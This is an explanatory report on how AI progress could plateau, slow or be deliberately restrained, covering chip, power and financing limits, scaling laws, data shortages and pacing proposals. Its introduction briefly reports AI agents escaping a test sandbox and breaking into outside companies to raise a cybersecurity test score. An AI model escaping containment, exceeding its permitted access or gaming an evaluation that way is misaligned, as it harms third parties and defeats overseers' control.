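# Scenarios in which AI development plateaus or is deliberately restrained: how they could come about, how likely they are, and what they mean for planning

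## What a plateau, a slowdown and a deliberate restraint are

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2010s, and many plans for the coming years assume that it will continue to. That assumption could fail in two ways. Improving AI at the recent rate could become too hard or too expensive, because chips, electricity, data or money run short, or because adding more of them improves AI less than it did before. People could also decide to restrain AI. A company might halt a training run that alarms its staff, and governments might forbid some kinds of development.

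In December 2026 AI is advancing very fast. The longest software tasks that leading models can finish about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, grew from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a study by the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were still climbing steeply. Another METR study that month suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at the developer Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models' abilities remain uneven, though. When METR asked models to design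 new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

The speed of AI development has also made people nervous. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps) had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, apparently to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development.

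### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. It is a neural network, a huge web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. Training software feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand.

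Pretraining uses most of the computation in a model's early development. The network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant.

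Developers then refine it, in large part through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever produced the good attempts. Sometimes people judge the attempts, but a computer can do it when the result is clearly right or wrong, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests. Automatic checking is cheap and has driven much of the recent improvement in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to arrange where success is vague or slow to appear, and Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example. Progress could therefore level off in some kinds of work while it continues in others.

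A trained model can also give better answers by computing for longer before it responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it. A model that answered immediately gave "a sugar cube". A model that first wrote out its reasoning considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected the pencil and the candle as poor fits, and answered "a coffee bean". During 2025, a growing share of the gains came from refining models after pretraining and from letting them compute for longer when used. Disappointing returns from pretraining would therefore not be enough by themselves to stop progress.

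### Compute, scaling laws and time horizons

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a basic arithmetic step. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Compute takes chips, power and money, all of which can run short. Governments can also count chips, so limiting compute is an obvious way to try to slow AI down.

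A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's error and its size, training data and compute. Developers train a series of small models, plot the errors, and extend the line to estimate how well a much larger model will perform before they pay to train it. Each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by roughly the same amount. This makes progress easier to predict, but steady gains become increasingly expensive because the inputs have to keep multiplying.

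The pattern has held across a millionfold range of model sizes, but no theory guarantees that it extends to sizes nobody has tried. A model with lower error is also not necessarily more useful. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

Many researchers use a measure closer to useful work called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

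A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans; agents usually finish much faster. It doesn't show that an agent can do any two-hour job, because the test tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria. Even within the tests, succeeding "half the time" is an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

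Increases in time horizon by the same multiple can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found in a re-analysis of 228 tasks that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Stopping, slowing and holding back

A plateau, or stall, is a period of years in which the capabilities of frontier models barely rise. Passenger aircraft speeds plateaued, climbing quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelling off at around 500 knots. In a slowdown, capabilities keep improving, but clearly more slowly than in recent years. The usual comparison is antibiotic discovery, which was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and slower afterwards. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* uses both analogies alongside its four scenarios.

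If AI progress is very fast, it can slow severely and still be fast. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 500-fold in three years. If the doubling time stretched to a year, they would still grow eightfold over the same period.

Both terms describe the frontier, not the spread of existing models through the economy. Far more people fly today than in 1960, at about the same speed, and AI use could similarly keep growing after capabilities level off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that software developers took up coding assistants within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Existing research would therefore keep reaching hospitals and offices for years after the frontier stopped advancing. GO-Science expects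 further gains from new ways of building AI into products, even if progress slows sharply. Developers can also train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a stronger one, which spreads abilities without extending them. This is called distillation. AI revenue and the speed of adoption are therefore poor evidence of whether the frontier is still advancing.

Restraint is any deliberate choice by developers, states or publics to develop AI more slowly than they could. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses a related term, "capability restraint", for the *ability* to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. The distinction matters because a government could acquire the ability and never use it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for this ability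 in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which called on the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The mildest form of restraint is a pause, a temporary stop to some training or release by one or more developers. Axios reported that Altman said the July break-ins had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A government could also order a pause. The first option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a compulsory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally.

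A moratorium goes further because it is a binding stop on a class of AI development until stated conditions are met. It therefore has no fixed end date, and developers cannot leave when it becomes inconvenient. The class might be autonomous AI, which pursues goals over many steps and acts in the world with little human direction.

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities improve while training continues. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He was not asking for a halt and said progress would still seem fast. Two months later, he described pausing as both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes that remark and argues instead for a pause as soon as possible, while the United States tries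 to negotiate an international deal.

It is unclear what pacing would involve in practice. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports the general idea but complains that no one knows what it means. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", in a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Taken literally, that is restraint without a slowdown, because AI would improve more slowly than it could but faster than it does now. When a politician favours pacing, it is therefore worth asking whether they want AI to improve more slowly than it does now or only more slowly than it could.

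Restraint can also create an overhang, which is capability that developers could reach quickly once a limit is lifted, because chips and methods can pile up while the limit is in force. Running out of chips mostly does not cause this problem. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by the philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, describes one version. If a ban covered only the use of powerful AI, investors could go on funding the research, and much stronger systems would arrive all at once when the ban ended.

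### Technical and cultural plateaus

*AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on how humanity might avoid destruction by AI, distinguishes the two routes. The first is a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. The second is a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful.

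Their strict definition covers a few thousand years and requires that AI never gain the power to threaten human survival. Twenty years without progress followed by a recovery would not meet it, and neither would a permanent plateau that began after AI had already become dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred relax the cultural half of the definition to include temporary moratoria, arguing that these give safety researchers more time. For planning over years or decades, it makes sense to relax both halves. A technical plateau then means that developers cannot make much better AI, or cannot do so soon, and a cultural plateau means that people choose not to.

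Some cases fall between the two. If AI research falters because funding dries up and researchers' attitudes change, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne let readers classify it as either. A sharper test is whether somebody who could go faster, and would gain by it, is holding back. A company that declines to train a model it could afford, because it fears the result, is holding back in this sense. Investors who leave because they expect no profit are not, so their departure is a shortage of money. Export controls on chips count as both, since the exporting state makes a choice and the country denied the chips faces a shortage.

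The distinction is useful because the two kinds of plateau call for different evidence. Whether a technical plateau occurs depends on how many chips factories can make, how much electricity is available, and how far the error falls with the next tenfold increase in compute. Researchers can measure most of this, although extrapolating the trends is risky. The main argument against such a plateau is also empirical, since capabilities have kept rising and the field keeps attracting talent and money.

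Those measurements can't show whether people will agree to stop. According to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, decision-makers would have to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and act together even though each stands to gain by continuing alone. Somebody would also have to enforce the agreement, perhaps through a treaty like those on chemical weapons, a taboo like the one on human cloning, or monitoring of AI chips. The relevant evidence is political and historical: what rivals do when one competitor stops, how earlier bans fared, and whether inspectors could detect violations.

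The same news can also make one kind of plateau more likely and the other less likely. Fast progress is evidence against a technical plateau, but it is one of Amodei's stated reasons for slowing down, and Leicht expects it to alarm people eventually. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, is the extreme case. It might get AI past obstacles that would stop human researchers, and few developments would do more to persuade governments to intervene. If AI progress instead stalled for technical reasons, much of the motive for restraint would disappear. Estimates of how likely each kind of plateau is therefore need to take the other into account.

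### Forecasts and scenarios

Writing about these futures takes two easily confused forms. One is the forecast, which attaches a probability to an event. For instance, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. Anyone can later check whether that happened and, over many such forecasts, whether events given a 50% chance happen about half the time.

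A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, used to test plans rather than to predict, and it usually has no probability attached. GO-Science describes five futures for 2030, and AI progress slows in two of them. This does not imply a 40% chance of a slowdown, because GO-Science expressly leaves the futures' likelihood out of scope. The futures are also not exclusive, since the world could begin in one and move into another. GO-Science excludes any intervention by the UK government so that officials can use the futures to try out policies. None of the five could therefore include a slowdown imposed by that government, however likely it was.

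GO-Science gives no odds for its scenarios, arguing that under deep uncertainty more data and calculation will not settle how likely each one is. That seems right as a warning against false precision, but it is less help to an official who has to plan for five scenarios with one budget. The official will end up weighting them somehow, if only by ignoring the ones that seem far-fetched. Signposts, which are observable events or measurements named in advance to show which scenario is unfolding, partly address this problem. Several years of flat time horizons would point to a plateau, and an agreement among the major powers to inspect one another's data centres would point to restraint.

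## How shortages of chips, power and money could slow AI

Training a frontier model takes money, chips, and data centres with enough electricity. The supply of each grows at a different rate and takes a different amount of time to expand. Most of the estimates in this table come from *AI scaling* and other work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used in AI.

| Link in the chain | Recent growth | Main limit | Time needed to expand |
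|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | about 1.8-fold in 2026 | cash flow and lenders' confidence | months to arrange, a year or more to pay out |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | chip factories and their equipment | about 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4–5 to build one |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024 | electricity and construction | 1–2 years, or 2–3 for the largest sites |
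| Compute in the largest training runs | about 5-fold a year since 2020 | developers' share of the world's chips, and the length of a run | weeks or months per run |

Each row of the table grows faster than the one above it, and that cannot last. Computing power outgrows spending mainly because a dollar buys about 30% more of it each year. Training runs have outgrown the chip supply because leading developers have taken a larger share of the world's chips and made each run longer. That share cannot exceed 100%, and a run that lasted for years would produce a model that was already out of date.

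### Chips, sites and training runs

Epoch AI estimates that sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, during the surge that followed ChatGPT's release, and have grown much more slowly since. The data show a possible further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Memory chips, which AI processors need in large amounts, are also scarce.

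Adding computing power takes longer at larger scales. A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. The machines for upgrading a chip factory take 12 to 18 months just to arrive. Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors want to see returns from one round before they pay for a much larger one, so longer projects also delay the next investment decision. By the essay's estimate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, rather than in 2030 as its earlier growth implied.

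That slowdown had not shown up in spending a year later. The essay started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

Data centres show a clearer gap. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with computing power equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. Epoch AI concluded in June, from satellite images and permits, that no site would be much larger until the second half of 2027. Two sites, Meta's Hyperion and one in Cedar Rapids, should then open within a few months of each other, each with more than three times Colossus 2's computing power. The record for the largest site would therefore barely rise for about a year, but that plateau would be a poor guide to the longer trend. Developers can also link several sites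 for one training run.

Electricity may be harder to find than buildings. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated US AI capacity at about 5 gigawatts and forecast in a joint study that the largest single training runs in 2030 would probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. One run could therefore need as much power as all US AI did when they wrote. Microsoft has already cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

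Training runs could still grow much larger despite these constraints. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by electricity and then by chip production. That is 400 times the largest run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, training compute would reach the 2024 figure in early 2029 if it grew fivefold a year, and at the end of 2030 if it grew threefold. Growth could therefore slow considerably and still reach that level by 2030.

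Epoch AI pays more attention to economics in its later studies. Its 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, still found that growth could continue to 2030, but listed investor sentiment and tight regulation alongside chips and energy as credible reasons it might not. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why growth could slow after that. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute, so their compute could grow faster than the total. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the chip industry, unless the world more than doubled its spending every year.

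Longer training runs will also stop adding to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that runs were lengthening about 1.4-fold a year and would last a full year by around 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute would have been about 3.6-fold.

### How long spending can keep growing

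Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, by the company figures in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, so the increase is about 80%. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and 5% of that is $6 trillion, or about six times what the United States spends on defence. The time needed to reach it at the same growth rate is

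ln(6,000 ÷ 740) ÷ ln(740 ÷ 410) ≈ 3.5 years.

Spending would be $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.4 trillion in 2028, $4.4 trillion in 2029 and $7.9 trillion in 2030. Allowing for 5% annual growth in world output adds only about four months.

The companies' own cash is the first source of funding to run short, and it already has. Epoch AI compared capital spending at these four companies and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash that a business generates before it invests. Spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In that quarter Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow, meaning they invested more than their operations brought in. Microsoft was the only one of the five largest spenders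 that did not. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%, according to The Next Web (2026).

The companies therefore depend increasingly on outside funding. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds. Bank analysts expect combined free cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to stay negative through 2028, according to *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site CFi.CN. The analysts do not see this as a sign of distress, partly because customers have committed to spend about $2.3 trillion with the four companies. But some of those customers are AI developers, so a fall in AI revenue would put some of the commitments in doubt.

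Lenders have been generous so far. When Anthropic announced $50 billion of American infrastructure in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of this for chips. Broadcom, which profits from the chip sale, guarantees most of the debt in a $30 billion portion. Lenders wanted 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Google guarantees much of the rent on the data centres.

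These guarantees make a single default less dangerous, but they would help less in a general bust, because Google's parent, Alphabet, is spending more cash than it generates and Broadcom's sales depend on the same boom. The Information is less optimistic than Epoch AI and calls capital the main bottleneck, citing Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that one gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion.

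Revenue eventually has to repay this spending. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026 after a steep six-month rise, but its growth slowed later in the year, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat in the autumn. Investors have become nervous about AI spending, which partly explains why Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October.

Analysts expect spending to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay near that level until 2030, far below the path to 5%, according to the consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. But their recent forecasts have been much too low. The consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, puts the turning point later, arguing that funding can keep up the pace until about 2029, and beyond that only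 if AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Otherwise, repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. The dates are uncertain, but growth of 80% a year will almost certainly end before 2030 unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

### A model of slower compute growth

How much would AI progress suffer? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the most explicit answer. They start by assuming that the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms *A*:

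*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*).

An algorithm that is twice as efficient is therefore worth as much as twice the compute. Next, they assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> *E*<sup>λ</sup>.

Here λ governs how much more experimental compute helps, and β governs how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. When *E* grows steadily, *A* settles into growing λ/β times as fast. If compute for training and compute for experiments also grow together, the two equations combine into

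growth of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, and growth rates are logarithmic. Between 2019 and 2025 both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates, which implies that ε was constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months.

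Whitfill and colleagues checked the constant ε on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had used the compute. However, the check covered only two families, and the line flattened slightly at the top.

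The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If they had to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. Taking the flattening into account lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

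The weakest assumption is that only compute limits progress in algorithms. This excludes the possibility that AI systems do enough research to speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues did test a version in which human researchers matter too, and halving compute growth then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But that test assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, so it doesn't cover the addition of millions of AI researchers.

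Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues there is a good chance that compute would not hold back such an acceleration, though it describes itself as a rough note. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. The speed-up METR suspects at Anthropic may be the start of that automation.

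Events since 2025 also fit the equations poorly. Between March 2024 and February 2026, time horizons doubled about every three months, more than twice as fast as the trend in the paper. OpenAI's compute growth did not speed up to match, staying at about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Each increase in compute has therefore apparently lengthened time horizons by more than it used to, and Whitfill and colleagues note that their estimated delays are upper bounds if so. One month of work is about 167 hours, less than four doublings above February's 12 hours. With a four-month doubling time, models would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown in compute growth begins. The equations are more useful for horizons of a year or longer, which models are more likely to reach after that slowdown.

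### From an investment bust to slower progress

If investors lost confidence in early 2027, new orders would fall quickly, but the supply of compute would not, because builders would finish many of the sites already under way. The lenders financing Anthropic's chips, for example, are paying out in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, and expect to have paid about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Developers would first feel the bust one or two years later, when compute grew more slowly because fewer data centres had been ordered. They would then run fewer experiments, find fewer improvements and train smaller models than planned. The effect on new models would be clearest in 2028 and 2029.

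A slowdown could come sooner at a developer that loses money. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI's electricity. A company that suddenly needed income could move chips from research to paying customers within weeks. But a bust would make chips cheaper to rent, and a developer that still had cash could buy up the computing capacity that others gave up.

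AI computing power would keep growing even if spending stayed flat for years. If spending levelled off after a year in which the stock of computing power tripled, as it did in 2025, the stock would still grow by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third. This assumes that chips keep improving by 30% per dollar each year and that no old ones are retired. Under the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, a four-month doubling time for time horizons would lengthen to about seven, nine and eleven months in those years. If spending instead halved immediately, the doubling time would lengthen to about a year. These would be severe slowdowns, but capabilities would still be far from a plateau. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly.

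### Chinese developers under chip controls

Chinese developers provide a partial test of how a compute shortage affects AI progress, because American export controls have left them with far less compute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow from about 81,000 H100 equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028, when the largest American site should have 3.7 million.

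Huawei cannot easily catch up with Nvidia because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

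Despite all this, Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could now widen to as much as nine months. If time horizons double every four months, Chinese models would then have a time horizon about a fifth as long as that of frontier models. That gap is substantial, but much smaller than the difference in hardware might suggest.

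However, this comparison understates how much scarcity slows development, because Chinese developers rented Western chips in overseas data centres and trained on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Both became harder in November 2026, when a new US rule restricted the overseas data centres and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. Chinese companies had long relied on both tactics, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

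Moonshot's estimate is weak support for the equations, although it resembles their prediction that halving compute growth would halve progress. It is a forecast from unnamed sources, and a company that releases models half as often may improve them more each time. The chip restrictions also arrived together with a crackdown on distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames both for the delay to GLM-5.5, Z.AI's next flagship model, so the chip shortage's share of the delay is unknown. Followers can also copy what leaders have discovered, but in a worldwide shortage there would be no one ahead to copy.

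### Whether efficiency can make up the difference

Developers can also get more from the chips they have. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Serving each customer with fewer chips frees the rest for research, unless customers use AI more, as they have so far. That May, Epoch AI found that demand for model output seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

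Better training algorithms help more directly. Figures from Whitfill and colleagues imply that they make compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 37 times. If that rate continued, effective compute would more than triple every year even if the amount of compute stayed the same. But finding better algorithms requires experiments, which also need compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in an earlier report that more efficient hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute. In its 2025 paper, METR likewise expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with extra work on algorithms making up part of the loss. Both judgements date from before AI did much of the research. A shortage of chips would matter much less if AI systems doing research could learn as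 much from small experiments as people now learn from large ones.

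## Whether data and training methods give diminishing returns

The supply of chips and electricity limits how much compute developers have. Their data and training methods affect how much they gain from that compute, and each of the main methods yields less per unit of compute as developers scale it up. Progress has continued because developers kept finding new methods and making the old ones more efficient. Several researchers have argued that this cannot go on much longer.

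### What the scaling law implies

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better prediction means lower loss.

In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

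loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>a</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>b</sup>.

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. *A*/*N*<sup>a</sup> is the error from having too small a model, and *B*/*D*<sup>b</sup> is the error from having too little text. *A* and *B* set the size of these errors, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

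The team used its results to train a model called Chinchilla, but the coefficients it published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their fit was clearly different, and DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their own fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

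loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/*D*<sup>0.3658</sup>.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each, or 1.4 trillion in all. The formula gives it a model-size error of 0.082 and a data error of 0.075, so its reducible loss is 0.157 out of a total of 1.97. The cheapest way to halve the reducible loss is to halve both errors. That takes 2<sup>1/0.3478</sup> ≈ 7.3 times as many parameters and 2<sup>1/0.3658</sup> ≈ 6.7 times as much text. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so it has to grow by a factor of

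7.3 × 6.7 ≈ 49.

Halving the reducible loss again takes another 49-fold increase, which brings the total to about 2,400 times the original compute. A developer whose training compute grew fivefold a year would need 2.4 years for each halving, and one whose compute grew threefold a year would need 3.5 years.

The factor of 49 is uncertain. Moving both exponents up or down by one standard error gives anything from 40 to 61, and DeepMind's original coefficients would have given 88. The practical advice to increase model size and data at about the same rate has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it still held after various changes to the original analysis.

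The extra compute seems to improve the model very little. Total loss falls from 1.97 to 1.90, which means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.0%. Even a perfect model could reach only 16.2%.

### From loss to useful ability

Small gains in accuracy can make a large difference to long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. With 1,000 steps, the same improvement takes the model from almost certain failure to a 37% chance of success. Anyone who counted only finished jobs would see an ability appear quite suddenly, even though accuracy per step had risen smoothly.

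But loss can also fall without much gain in ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with hard reasoning, and a model can lower it by learning obscure names and turns of phrase. The OECD therefore considers it possible that scaling will keep improving text prediction but stop improving the abilities that matter economically.

GPT-4.5, the large model that OpenAI withdrew, is the usual example of diminishing returns. On LMArena, a site where people compare answers from different models, users did not prefer it to an updated version of the older GPT-4o, although GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token of output. Users did not prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4o either, even though GPT-5 scored 99.6% on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. Experts consulted by the OECD suggested that many users never ask for competition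 mathematics and so would not notice the improvement. Some users also disliked GPT-5's cooler tone. User preference and loss are both poor guides to whether capabilities have levelled off.

### The limited stock of human text

Under the scaling law, better models require more text as well as more compute. Developers have increased their training data about 2.6-fold a year since 2010, according to the OECD, while the web is growing much more slowly. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the public stock of human text was worth about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated training on the same text. They expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032.

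At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run would need about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. That is more than 50 times the compute used to train Grok 4, but only about a seventh of what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Developers would therefore run out of text before they ran out of electricity. After that, they could only make the model larger, and by the corrected formula even an infinitely large model would remove just over half of the remaining reducible loss. This is a rough guide at best, because the formula was fitted to DeepMind models with at most about 16 billion parameters.

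Developers can get around the limit by training on video and audio, having models write new training data (known as synthetic data), or choosing their text more carefully. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research in which better data reduced the number of tokens needed per parameter.

Training on synthetic data is largely circular without checking, because a model that trains on its own raw output learns nothing new about the world and may amplify its mistakes. If the output is checked, the model can learn from it. For example, a model can attempt the same programming problem a thousand times while software runs every attempt and discards the failures. The surviving programs are correct solutions that no person had to write, and the information in them comes from the test. As with reinforcement learning, this depends on having an automatic test that takes little compute to run.

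The OECD expects datasets to keep growing until 2030, helped by synthetic data and better selection. This forecast seems reasonable for subjects where answers can be tested, but elsewhere the shortage of text remains a serious obstacle.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

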